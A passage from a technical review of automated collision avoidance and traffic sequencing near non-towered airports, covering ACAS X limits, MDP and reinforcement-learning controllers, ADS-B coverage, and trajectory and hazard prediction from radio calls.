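Aircraft in a traffic pattern fly close together on purpose. Two aircraft 15 seconds apart on the downwind leg are about 2,300 feet from each other at the same height, which is normal. A collision-avoidance system needs a model that includes this normal behavior to distinguish it from danger.

In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued far fewer advisories than TCAS overall but 2,783 more during parallel approaches. The designers had left these approaches out of the model because they are safe unless someone makes a mistake, so the logic treated planned approaches as threats. The encounter MDP has the same problem in a traffic circuit, because it models pilots as steering at random and gives no extra probability to the turn that nearly every pilot on downwind is about to make.

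ACAS X also stops issuing advisories below about the height of the traffic pattern. In Asmar's version, an aircraft climbing after takeoff receives no advisories until it passes 1,100 feet, and a descending aircraft can receive them down to 900 feet. If these are heights above the ground, an airplane that takes off and levels off at the usual pattern height of 1,000 feet could not receive a resolution advisory anywhere in the circuit. An arriving aircraft at the same height could receive them until it started its descent to land.

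Most of the NMACs in Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's simulation happened on the runway or in the turn from base to final, where both aircraft would be below the altitude limit. At a hearing on the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, Suchy said that TCAS and ACAS Xa would have given only a traffic alert under their current limits, according to FlightGlobal.

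A version for small airports could lower the limits, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute from pattern altitude reaches the ground in 40 seconds, so climbing is the remaining option. A climb on final approach is a go-around, which puts the aircraft back into the circuit with the other traffic. The encounter MDP does not account for what happens then, because its calculation ends when the aircraft meet.

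An alert that doesn't recommend a maneuver may be more useful at this height. AVweb's *MIT Research Aims To Prevent Midairs* describes a separate MIT system for light aircraft that uses broadcast positions and has two levels of warning, one for converging paths and one for a severe risk of collision. It gave few false alarms in tests. The pilot still has to find the other aircraft and decide what to do, as pilots at these airports already must.

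Collision-avoidance systems do not sequence aircraft for landing. Suppose two aircraft join the downwind leg ten seconds apart at 90 knots. The gap is about 1,500 feet, three times the horizontal limit of an NMAC, so a collision-avoidance system does not need to intervene. But the second aircraft will reach the runway ten seconds after the first has touched down. To widen the gap by 50 seconds, its pilot has to extend the downwind leg by 25 seconds, since the extra distance must be flown back on final. If base and final take 40 seconds each, the pilot needs that advice more than two minutes before landing, but the ACAS X table covers only the next 40 seconds.

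Slowing down also works only over longer periods. Flying 10 knots slower opens a gap of about 340 feet in 20 seconds. After a minute the gap is about 1,000 feet, which is enough to help a controller who acts early. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) built an MDP that advises only speed changes. Its risk ratios were 6 to 69 times those of the versions that advise climbs or turns, and it alerted three to four times as often.

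The tables for two-aircraft encounters are small because a vertical advisory does not change horizontal motion, so the vertical and horizontal problems can be solved separately. Sequencing does not allow this separation, because an instruction to extend downwind changes an aircraft's horizontal motion and its gap to every aircraft behind it. A sequencing model therefore has to include the positions of all the aircraft and the state of the runway together.

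## Many aircraft at once: airport surfaces, en-route sectors and learned controllers

Departures from a busy airport are one of the easier problems with many aircraft, because the aircraft all taxi to the same runway in single file. Controllers decide when each one can leave the ramp, the parking area around the terminals. If they release aircraft too early, the aircraft queue with their engines running, and if too late, the runway sits idle.

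### Releasing departures at LaGuardia

Burgain, Kim and Feron (2013), in *Valuating Surface Surveillance Technology for Collaborative Multiple-Spot Control of Airport Departure Operations*, model this decision as an MDP, using 2006 data from New York's LaGuardia Airport. They divide the taxiway into boxes 200 meters long, each with room for one aircraft. Aircraft pass through nine boxes to reach the runway from the farther ramp and three from the nearer one. Up to seven aircraft can wait at the runway.

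The state records which boxes hold an aircraft and how many aircraft are waiting. *Environmental benefits of enhanced surveillance technology on airport departure operations* (Burgain and Feron, 2018) gives a smaller example with one ramp and six boxes. The digits 1 001101 011 mean that the ramp has just released an aircraft, the third, fourth and sixth boxes are full, and three aircraft (011 in binary) are waiting. Together the digits form the binary number 619, so this is state 619.

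Once a minute, the controller can release an aircraft from either ramp, from both or from neither. Each taxiing aircraft then moves forward with probability 0.91 if the next box is free. The number of takeoffs in that minute is the sum of two random draws, with probabilities 0.514 and 0.093, which reproduces the average and the spread of LaGuardia's takeoff rate in heavy traffic. The cost of a minute is

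$$C = N + w\,I$$

where $N$ is the number of taxiing aircraft, $I$ is 1 if no aircraft is waiting at the runway and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the cost of an idle runway relative to one taxiing aircraft. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's pattern model does the reverse and charges for aircraft that stay parked.

Burgain and colleagues solve the model by linear programming. The unknowns are the shares of time the airport spends in each state under each decision. The shares must add up to one, and the airport must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The shares that meet these conditions with the lowest long-run average cost give the best decision for each state. Minimizing this average requires no discount factor.

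The problem stays small because the model doesn't distinguish one aircraft from another. Nine boxes and a queue of zero to seven aircraft allow only 4,096 arrangements, not counting the markers for the ramps. Adding traffic doesn't enlarge the model, but each extra box doubles the number of arrangements. For large airports with several terminals, taxiways and runways, Burgain and Feron expected the linear program to far exceed the computing power available to them.

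Burgain and colleagues compared the MDP policy with a threshold rule, which releases aircraft whenever the number taxiing is at or below a set limit. This rule treats five aircraft near the runway the same as five that have just left the ramp. At the same takeoff rate near capacity, the MDP policy reduced the number of taxiing aircraft by 4 percent at LaGuardia and 6 percent in a similar model of Seattle-Tacoma. With ten aircraft taxiing, a 4 percent reduction is less than half an aircraft. They computed these gains within the model, and they note that aircraft waiting at the ramp exit still have their engines running.

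Their test of incomplete information at Seattle matters more for small airports. They assumed a controller that knows only how many aircraft are taxiing and whether the box at each ramp exit is free. It estimates the most likely state and takes the best action for it. This controller did slightly worse than the threshold rule, although it had more information. Once it could also observe the taxiway in front of the ramps, it performed almost as well as with full information. A policy computed for known positions can therefore do worse than a rule that only counts aircraft if the position estimates are poor.

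### Why exact solution fails in an en-route sector

An en-route sector is a block of airspace in which a controller guides aircraft between airports. British controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The state includes each aircraft's position, heading, altitude and planned route, and an action is an instruction to change heading, altitude or speed. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a controller has between 100 and 200 possible instructions for each aircraft.

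Even a coarse table of such a sector is impossibly large. If a square sector 120 miles across is divided into 5-mile cells, with headings in steps of 10 degrees and 39 altitude levels, one aircraft has about 809,000 possible states, two have about 650 billion, and ten have about 10⁵⁹. The method used for LaGuardia, which ignores which aircraft is which, helps little here because aircraft in a sector have different routes and don't follow each other in a line.

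*A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance* (Bertram, Wei and Zambreno, 2022) points out that value iteration takes only polynomial time in the number of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality. Researchers respond by learning a policy from simulated traffic, giving each aircraft its own decision-maker, or approximating the answer for the current situation only.

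### Learning from simulated trial and error

*Reinforcement learning* replaces the table with a function, usually a neural network. The network chooses actions in simulated traffic, and an algorithm adjusts it according to the resulting rewards. Training never reaches most states, so the network has to generalize from the states covered in training.

Carvell and colleagues use a common algorithm, proximal policy optimization. It trains one function that gives the probability of each action and another, the critic, that predicts the total reward to come. When the result of an action is better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar states, but limits the size of each change to keep training stable.

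Their work is part of Project Bluebird, a British research program on AI for air traffic control. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides most of the country's air traffic services. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts take part.

The study puts two Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet in an invented sector with crossing routes. Each run lasts 30 minutes and advances in six-second steps, the interval between British radar updates. The state has four numbers for each aircraft: the turn needed to reach the next point on its route, the turn needed to reach the point after that, its distance from the route's centerline, and the time since its last instruction. When the task includes collision avoidance, the state also contains the distance and bearing from one aircraft to the other.

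In each step, the network can do nothing or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, for a total of five actions. The reward penalizes straying from the route, frequent instructions and flight paths that would bring the aircraft close together if neither turned. Each instruction sets the penalty for frequent instructions to 1 point, and the penalty then falls by 0.1 per step until it reaches zero after a minute. Seven turns issued a minute apart therefore add up to 38.5 penalty points before weighting, while seven in consecutive steps add up to 11.5, so the network learns to issue turns in bursts.

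*Action stacking* combines a burst of instructions into one. After training, the program queries the network, updates the assigned heading without advancing the clock, and repeats this until the network returns no action or switches to the other aircraft. The pilot hears "turn right 70 degrees" instead of seven calls for 10 degrees. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The network with 37 actions could order turns of up to 90 degrees directly.

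| Task | Policy | Instructions per run | Runs with less than 5 miles' separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow routes | No penalty for instructions | 113.0 | Not reported |
| Follow routes | Penalty | 14.5 | Not reported |
| Follow routes | Penalty and stacking | 7.2 | Not reported |
| Follow routes | 37 actions | 6.3 | Not reported |
| Follow routes and avoid each other | Penalty and stacking | 81.2 | 1 |
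| Follow routes and avoid each other | 37 actions | 126.3 | 9 |

Five actions with stacking do about as well as 37 for following routes. Carvell and colleagues call the difference between 7.2 and 6.3 instructions statistically insignificant, though at about 1.95 standard errors it just misses the usual threshold. When aircraft must avoid each other, the smaller set has a clearer advantage after about 60 hours of training per network.

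The avoidance results are still far from what a controller would accept. The stacked policy issued 81 instructions per run to two aircraft, or 2.7 a minute. That is about 41 per aircraft, but the training reward counts a run as successful only if there are fewer than 30. One loss of separation in 100 runs would also be far too many in service. The study reports no runs without a controller, so it is unclear how many conflicts the policy prevented.

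Many earlier studies made the task easier by limiting the instructions the controller could give. Carvell and colleagues cite Brittain and Wei, whose learned controller could only tell aircraft to speed up, slow down or hold their speed, and note that most of the earlier studies leave out climbs and descents.

### One decision-maker for each aircraft

In the Bluebird study, one network directs both aircraft, and a third aircraft would require more inputs, more actions and new training. In a *multi-agent* model, each aircraft has its own decision-maker. The model is *decentralized* if each decision-maker acts on what it can observe, without a central computer. The decision-makers are often copies of one policy that considers only nearby traffic, so the policy's size doesn't depend on how many aircraft are flying. But each copy controls only its own aircraft and has to respond to what the others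 do.

*Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies this approach to drones and air taxis. Like ACAS X, it uses value iteration to compute a table for two aircraft, but its actions are turns. With several intruders, it combines the pairs as ACAS X does, by comparing each advisory's worst result. This ignores how an advisory that helps with one intruder affects the encounters with the others.

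To correct for this, Li and colleagues train a neural network that adjusts the table's values:

$$Q(s,a) \approx (1-w)\,Q_{\text{table}}(s,a) + w\,\delta(s,a)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\delta$ is the network's output and $w$ is its weight. In the version that did best, the network's inputs describe the four closest intruders and the aircraft's destination. The network only has to learn a correction to the table, so it does not start from scratch. During training, one aircraft learned while the others followed the uncorrected table.

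The simulated aircraft flew between random points in an area of 10 by 10 kilometers, all at the same altitude. The next table gives the number of NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, where an NMAC here means two aircraft within 150 meters of each other.

| Takeoffs per hour in the area | No system | Table, all intruders | Table, closest intruder only | Table with learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
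| 500 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 4,000 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 5.1 |
| 6,000 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 29.0 | 17.4 |

At 6,000 takeoffs an hour, applying the table to all intruders was worse than using no system. The aircraft dodged so much that they flew 7.7 times the direct distance, and each detour led to more encounters. With the learned correction, they flew 1.6 times the direct distance.

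Rates per flight hour understate the risk per flight of any system that lengthens flights. If speeds are equal, NMACs per flight can be compared by multiplying each hourly rate by the relative length of the route. With the uncorrected table, there were about eight times as many NMACs per flight as with no system at the highest density, and the learned correction cut them by a factor of three, compared with five for the hourly rate.

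These densities are far above those of any small airport, but the same thing can happen in a traffic pattern. Extending one aircraft's downwind leg to protect the aircraft ahead delays everyone behind it and keeps more aircraft in the pattern at once. A controller that handles conflicts pair by pair would not account for these effects.

### Solving only the current situation

Fast approximate solvers are a form of online planning. One such solver, Monte Carlo tree search, concentrates its simulations on the action sequences that have turned out well so far. It can stop at any time and return the best action it has found, so a faster processor usually gives a better answer by running more simulations in the same time.

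Bertram and colleagues' FastMDP avoids both the table and the search. Suppose an aircraft always moves exactly as commanded, and the only reward is $r$ for reaching a goal. The value of a state that is $d$ steps from the goal is then

$$V = \gamma^{d}\, r$$

Each reward produces a peak of known shape, and the algorithm builds the values it needs from these peaks. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 100, a state ten steps away has a value of 100 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 60, which the algorithm can calculate directly instead of through repeated sweeps.

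When aircraft did not know each other's intentions, FastMDP had fewer losses of separation and fewer NMACs than either tree search or ORCA, and it used less computation. ORCA is a widely used geometric method in which aircraft share the work of avoiding each other. FastMDP did nearly as well as a tree search that knew every aircraft's intentions. It can also take much less time than building a table in advance. Bertram and colleagues cite a project on multi-rotor aircraft that took 11 days to find a suitable grid of states and three weeks to tune the model.

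The formula holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes and the problem ends at the goal. These assumptions are reasonable for an aircraft that steers itself, but not for a ground controller whose pilots may decline an advisory.

### Agents in a trainee controller's exam

Simulated rewards do not show whether a controller would approve of the result. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, Thomas and colleagues therefore gave two Bluebird agents the simulator exam from NATS's five-month basic course. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for good flight paths with an optimization algorithm; neither uses reinforcement learning. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises that the researchers had kept hidden from the agents. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor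 gave the final grades.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill, so both agents failed. The grades seem reasonably reliable. In a separate check, at least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some controlled by agents and others by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and they agreed as closely on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

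Both agents failed on safety even though they kept the required separation throughout. Instructors expect a controller to *ensure* separation, meaning the aircraft would stay apart even if the controller issued no further instructions. The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk did not do this, and one unsafe clearance.

This standard conflicts with how an MDP policy gains its advantage. In the earlier runway example, the best policy was to continue toward an occupied runway and decide one step later. That keeps the aircraft apart only if the later instruction arrives, so an instructor would probably mark it as a failure. The action-stacking reward comes closer to the instructors' standard because it penalizes projected paths as well as actual losses of separation, whereas the traffic-pattern model's reward counts only collisions.

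Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, explained the first results differently in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the air navigation providers' trade association. The researchers had to shorten one agent's planning horizon so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and Cannon blamed processing power rather than the agent's logic. That may explain that agent's poor planning, but it doesn't explain Hawk's results. Hawk improved between January and August because the developers changed its rules, and it still failed on safety.

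Agents have also worked alongside controllers on recorded traffic. Karp and Iannotta, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe a trial in which an agent handled flights at 20,000 to 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on its work. The Turing Institute called the results promising. The next planned step was a shadow trial in 2026, in which an agent would receive live data but send instructions only to simulated aircraft. NATS does not appear to have published a result. Its partners expect regulators to take a very long time to approve an autonomous controller. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes Bluebird's simulator, also treats live use as requiring much more validation.

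### Which premises hold at a non-towered airport

The en-route studies assume that the controller tracks every aircraft, that pilots hear and follow every instruction, that routes are on file and that aircraft performance is known. None of these assumptions fully holds near an airport without a tower.

The Bluebird agents receive every aircraft's position from the simulator, and the exam leaves out aircraft without transponders. If a controller cannot detect one of four aircraft in a pattern, it misses three of the six pairs that could conflict. The policy treats the missing aircraft's location as empty and may direct others into it. The Seattle result suggests that a simple rule could do better than an optimized policy in that case.

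Bluebird sends instructions directly to the simulator, so none get lost. The action-stacking study measures each new turn from the heading the controller last assigned, not the one the aircraft is flying. If a pilot misses "turn right 70 degrees", the state still records the turn as given, and nothing in it prompts the network to repeat the call. Stacking makes a missed call worse, because the aircraft misses the whole turn instead of 10 degrees of it. Radio time is also scarce. Four pilots in a pattern already make about three calls a minute, and the avoidance policy would add 2.7.

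En-route pilots almost always comply with instructions because they are mandatory, while pilots at a non-towered airport can decline advice. A policy trained with near-certain compliance would overestimate the effect of its instructions there, especially when several pilots must cooperate. For example, Hawk sometimes separates two aircraft by turning both. If each pilot independently complies with probability 0.9, both comply 81 percent of the time. A better policy would favor solutions that still work if one pilot doesn't comply.

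This premise is the easiest to repair in a learned controller, because the simulator can include pilots who disobey during training. The ACAS X experiments with random pilot delays suggest that such training worsens performance only slightly when pilots do respond. But the designer would still need the measurement of α that the traffic-pattern model lacks.

The action-stacking study describes each aircraft with four numbers. Three of them refer to the aircraft's route, as does the penalty for straying. A VFR pilot may have no route on file, which would leave these three numbers undefined. The standard traffic pattern can partly stand in for a route, since most aircraft on downwind will turn base, but it doesn't show when the pilot will turn or whether the aircraft will stop after landing or fly another circuit. The policy has to treat these intentions as hidden and allow for several possibilities,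 which makes its advice later or more cautious. FastMDP did well without knowing intentions, but it was tested in simulated air-taxi traffic where every aircraft could steer itself clear.

Every aircraft in the action-stacking study is a Boeing 757. At a small airport, a business jet at 140 knots may follow a trainer at 90. Suppose the jet is one nautical mile behind when the trainer has two miles left to fly. If both hold their speeds, the trainer needs 80 seconds to reach the runway and the jet needs 77, so the jet would catch the trainer before landing. A policy that assumes equal speeds would predict a steady one-mile gap until landing. Adding each aircraft's speed to the state would fix much of this. It would multiply the size of a lookup table, but a neural network would need only one more input per aircraft.

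The separation standard would also have to change. The penalty for close paths in the action-stacking study is based on a separation of 5 nautical miles, and the whole traffic pattern fits within that distance. Two aircraft flying a normal circuit one mile apart on the downwind leg would receive about 95 percent of the maximum penalty, so a network trained with this reward would learn to break up the pattern.

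## Detecting aircraft and inferring what their pilots intend

Every model described so far starts with a list of aircraft and their positions, and a rule for where each one is likely to go next. At an airport without a tower, a controller would have to work out this information from the equipment the aircraft carry and what their pilots say on the radio.

### Which aircraft transmit their position

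ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives other aircraft's transmissions. The federal regulations in the eCFR require ADS-B Out in Class A, B and C airspace, above Class B and C areas up to 10,000 feet, within 30 nautical miles of the busiest airports, in most Class E airspace above 10,000 feet and in some airspace over the Gulf coast. They require transponders, which reply to radar with an altitude, in nearly the same airspace. An aircraft flying circuits at a small airport outside these areas needs neither ADS-B Out nor a transponder.

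Aircraft built without an engine-driven electrical system are exempt from the ADS-B Out requirement even inside the 30-mile ring, as long as they stay out of Class B and C airspace and below the ceiling of that airspace. AOPA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, gives the example of the Piper Cub, a two-seat trainer from the 1930s. Pilots of aircraft with ADS-B Out must leave it on everywhere, except on some government missions or when a controller directs otherwise. The transponder rule is looser and lets pilots switch theirs off in most Class G traffic patterns.

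Estimates of how many aircraft lack ADS-B Out are rough. An FAA filing on omb.report, based on May 2020 data, puts the number of unequipped general aviation aircraft at 57,000. uAvionix's *Harnessing the Shifting Landscape of ADS-B Equipage*, written five years after the requirement took effect, estimates from FAA data that 20,000 to 30,000 unequipped aircraft and helicopters fly low in uncontrolled airspace. uAvionix sells ADS-B equipment, so it has an incentive to report a high number, but the drop since 2020 is plausible.

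If the general aviation fleet has about 200,000 aircraft, 20,000 to 30,000 unequipped aircraft would be 10 to 15 percent of it. A receiver would then detect all four aircraft in a random group of four only 52 to 66 percent of the time. The figure for a given airport could be well above or below this, because unequipped aircraft probably fly less than others but gather at airports where the rules don't require the equipment.

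The research described below comes from Pittsburgh-Butler, which is within 30 miles of Pittsburgh International, and Half Moon Bay, which is within 30 miles of San Francisco International. Nearly every aircraft that close to a major airport has to transmit. A method that works at either airport could miss more traffic at a remote one, where fewer aircraft have to transmit.

### What the transmission contains

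An airborne aircraft must transmit its position and velocity at least once a second. The position must be accurate to within 0.05 nautical miles, or 93 meters, and no more than two seconds old. That accuracy is easily enough to tell which leg of the pattern an aircraft is on, since a 40-second leg is about 1,840 meters long, but it is less adequate for judging a near mid-air collision, which has a horizontal limit of 152 meters.

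The message also gives the aircraft's category, its altitude, usually its call sign, and whether it has ADS-B In. The traffic-pattern model ignores speed, and the category helps fill that gap because a jet and a trainer belong to different categories. The required items don't include where the pilot intends to turn or whether the aircraft will stop after landing.

### Cost, privacy and the bill in Congress

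Owners have objected to the price of ADS-B since before it became mandatory. In its filing, the FAA projects 19,000 new installations a year and an annual cost of $50.6 million, which is about $2,700 per aircraft if the whole cost comes from new installations. For the owner of an old Cub, that could be a noticeable fraction of the aircraft's value.

The newer objection, according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Administrator on ADS-B Billing*, comes from pilots who say that a growing number of airports and local authorities use ADS-B tracking to charge fees. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told the magazine that this was "not the intended use of ADS-B" and worried that pilots might make unsafe choices to avoid the fees. The rules forbid pilots to turn off an installed transmitter, but an owner who doesn't need one can choose not to buy it. An automated controller would log every landing, so its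 operator would probably have to promise not to bill pilots.

On December 7, 2026, congressional leaders announced a deal on the ROTOR Act, a response to the January 2025 collision near Washington. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that aircraft already required to have ADS-B Out, including general aviation aircraft, would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the requirement covers "all aircraft", which seems to be loose wording. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reports that the bill allows portable receivers in some smaller aircraft, which may keep their costs low. Both chambers still have to pass the bill.

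The bill would do little to help a controller detect aircraft. It narrows an exemption that let military aircraft fly without transmitting, but otherwise it adds receivers to aircraft that already transmit. A Piper Cub at a rural field would be as hard to detect in 2032 as it is now. The bill would benefit pilots by giving more of them a traffic display in the cockpit.

### Finding the other aircraft

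A ground station can use other sensors to look for aircraft that don't transmit.

| Sensor on the ground | What the aircraft needs | What the sensor gives | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | ADS-B Out | Position, altitude, velocity, usually identity | Unequipped aircraft |
| Transponder interrogator | A transponder, switched on | Altitude and distance | Aircraft without a transponder |
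| Radar that detects reflections | Nothing | Position | Identity, and aircraft hidden by terrain |
| Radio direction finder | A radio in use | Direction of the speaker | Silent aircraft |
| Camera | Nothing | Direction, perhaps type | Distance, darkness and cloud |

Patrikar and colleagues placed a receiver at Pittsburgh-Butler that also picked up a service in which ground stations broadcast the radar positions of aircraft without ADS-B Out. The service helps only where radar coverage reaches down to the traffic pattern.

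Radio direction finding uses an antenna array to measure the direction a voice transmission comes from. If the bearing is accurate to 3 degrees, the error two miles away is about 190 meters, which is small enough to distinguish an aircraft on downwind from one on final. However, two aircraft following each other down the final approach have almost the same bearing from the runway, so distinguishing them requires a second antenna off to the side. The method is mainly useful for matching a voice to a track.

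Cameras work without cooperation from the aircraft, but their range is limited. In a camera that spreads 3,840 pixels over 60 degrees, the 11-meter wingspan of a Cessna 172 covers about 20 pixels at 2 kilometers and 8 at 5 kilometers. A distant wingtip or nose covers far fewer. A single camera also can't measure distance directly.

Aircraft can also carry radar and cameras. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the US Congress's auditing agency, GAO, lists ADS-B, sensors and radar as ways for drones to detect other aircraft. A ground controller would benefit from these only if the aircraft sent the data down, and the small aircraft most in need of help are the least likely to carry the equipment.

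Drones are also hard to detect. General Aviation News' *The Sky is Getting Crowded* (2026) cites estimates of 1.18 million commercial drones by 2029 and more than 1.9 million recreational ones. Regulations bar drones from transmitting ADS-B Out unless they fly on a flight plan in contact with controllers or have the FAA's permission, partly because so many transmitters would crowd the channel. So adding ADS-B receivers would not reveal them. Small drones generally stay below 400 feet, but an aircraft on a normal final approach descends through that height a little over a mile from the runway.

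### One track, two plans

Even if a controller knows an aircraft's exact position, they can't tell from its track what the pilot plans to do. Suppose two training aircraft fly the same downwind leg on different days, at the same speed and height. One pilot is about to turn base, and the other will extend the leg to let a faster aircraft land first. Their tracks are identical until the first pilot turns.

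Patrikar and colleagues tried to predict such choices in 2021. Their data set, TrajAir, combines recordings from Pittsburgh-Butler, made between September 2020 and April 2021, with weather reports. They also trained a neural network, TrajAirNet, that takes 11 seconds of every aircraft's track, together with the wind, and generates possible paths for the next 120 seconds. An attention mechanism weighs how much each aircraft matters to the others. The network has no access to radio calls.

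In tests on four separate weeks, the predicted positions after 120 seconds were off by an average of about 1.5 kilometers, compared with 4.2 kilometers for assuming that each aircraft holds its velocity and 2.5 kilometers for copying the most similar track in the training data. An aircraft flying at 46 meters per second covers 5.5 kilometers in that time. An error of 1.5 kilometers is most of a leg, so the predictor often can't determine which leg an aircraft will be on.

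The measure is also lenient, because it counts only the closest of the network's five predictions for each aircraft. A model that guessed at random whether a pilot would turn or extend would include the right choice among five guesses 97 percent of the time. The score therefore measures whether the model can produce the right maneuver, but a controller also needs to know how likely that maneuver is.

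### Adding the radio calls

*Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) uses the same airport but adds pilots' radio calls. A speech recognition model transcribes each call. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, then identifies the speaker and assigns an intention from a fixed list: takeoff, landing, crosswind, downwind or base for each runway direction, departure to the north, south, east or west, and two labels for everything else. A third network combines the latest label with 11 seconds of track and predicts where the aircraft will be 120 seconds later.

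The researchers tested the first two steps on 250 recorded calls that people had transcribed and labeled. Models did much better with background information, which included local terms, 50 labeled examples, and a current list of nearby aircraft with their types and positions.

| | With background information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Words transcribed wrongly | 34% | 61% |
| Speaker identified correctly | 94.8% | 63.6% |
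| Intention labeled correctly | 82.8% | 32.8% |

Many of the errors behind the high word error rate don't change the meaning. The 17 percent of intentions identified incorrectly matter more, because they go directly into the prediction.

The next table gives the error of the best of ten predictions, in kilometers, for two of the older test weeks and for a week in June with complete audio.

| Method | Older week 2 | Older week 3 | June week |
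|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.31 | 4.30 | Not reported |
| TrajAirNet, run again | 1.72 | 1.91 | 1.39 |
| GooDFlight, a larger model without radio | 0.40 | 0.48 | Not reported |
| Track and radio calls | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

GooDFlight did better with tracks alone, so a good score does not require radio calls. The researchers could not run GooDFlight because its code is not public, but they expect that adding radio calls would improve it too.

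It is unclear how much of the gain over TrajAirNet comes from the radio. When the researchers retrained their network without intention labels, the error rose by about 0.6 kilometers. But when they kept the trained network and shuffled the labels among aircraft, so that many were wrong, the error rose by only 0.16 kilometers. For aircraft with an unknown intention, the error was 0.1 kilometers higher than for the rest. Wrong labels should normally raise the error at least as much as missing labels. The two experiments may use slightly different error measures, or the network without labels may have trained badly. The safest estimate seems to be that the radio reduces the error by 0.1 to 0.6 kilometers.

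Longer tracks did not improve the predictions, so a controller would learn little about an aircraft's next move by watching it for another minute. Radio calls several minutes old were nearly as useful as recent ones, presumably because a pilot who announces a landing usually still intends to land.

The researchers compare their prediction error with a proposed separation standard of 1,500 feet (0.457 kilometers) for autonomous aircraft near airports. Their average error is about as large, at 0.49 kilometers, even counting only the best of ten predictions. They tested at one airport, predicted each aircraft separately, and did not connect the predictions to a system that acts on them.

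### Language models as judges of safety

Darrell and colleagues ask a language model directly whether a traffic situation is dangerous, without first predicting a track. Their full design takes radio transcripts, weather reports, ADS-B tracks and an aeronautical chart. They tested the full design on one real recording from Half Moon Bay, and a text-only version on 100 synthetic scenarios.

To make a scenario, a program picks aircraft, positions and one of 12 hazard types, which include ordinary traffic. GPT-4o then writes the radio calls, and people with flying experience check the result. Six scenarios served as examples in the prompts, and the other 94 were used for testing, 63 of them dangerous and 31 normal. Six models each ran with zero, three or six examples, and with or without step-by-step reasoning, for 36 conditions. The researchers repeated all 36 on a harder task that separates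 warnings from imminent hazards.

The results are macro F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of a model's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it catches, and the macro version averages the scores for "danger" and "normal". A model that always answered "danger" would score 0.40. Scores were above 0.85 in 24 of the 36 conditions, including at least one for every model. With three categories instead of two, the best score was 0.83, and the models' answers differed most on how imminent a danger was.

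| Model, best condition | Dangers missed, of 63 | False alarms, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |

Qwen and Claude, at the top of the ranking, differ by only one scenario, so their order means little. Each model's best condition was also chosen using the same test that it is scored on, which inflates all the scores.

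False alarms would be a bigger problem in use than the table suggests, because most real traffic is uneventful. Suppose one situation in a hundred is dangerous and a system performs like Qwen, catching 98 percent of dangers and raising false alarms in 6.5 percent of safe situations. Only about 13 percent of its alarms would be real, and pilots would soon start ignoring them.

The synthetic transcripts also make the task easier than it would be with real radio traffic. GPT-4o wrote each one from exact positions, so the positions pilots report are nearly always correct unless the hazard is a wrong call. Its instructions said not to repeat a position unless there was a conflict, so a repeated position hints at a conflict. In one published sample, a pilot announces a "near midair". Reviewers confirmed that every label was unambiguous, which removes the cases that would be hardest in practice.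 The researchers added artificial noise to the audio and found that the scores held up fairly well, but they acknowledge that their data can't fully reproduce the accents, noise and timing of a live frequency.

Real pilots also do not always make every position call, and the prompt tells the model to treat any missing call as a danger. In the Half Moon Bay recording, the transcript of the first circuit has a crosswind call and a base call but no downwind or final call. The recording therefore counts as dangerous within three minutes, although there was no conflict.

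OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since the study. These would probably make fewer mistakes reading transcripts, but they still can't recover facts that nobody said on the radio.

### A call that fits two aircraft

The real recording contains such a gap. In the Half Moon Bay conflict, the pilot on downwind had announced a plan to "turn base after the traffic on short final". The transcript almost certainly merges two arrivals, since it also places the straight-in aircraft four miles out and then, six seconds later, seven miles out.

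Projected forward from their earlier calls, the two aircraft were about 1.8 and 3.3 miles from the runway at the time of the announcement. "The traffic on short final" most naturally means the nearer one. When the pilot turned base 40 seconds later, that aircraft was about a mile out, and the other, whose pilot then complained, was a little over two miles out.

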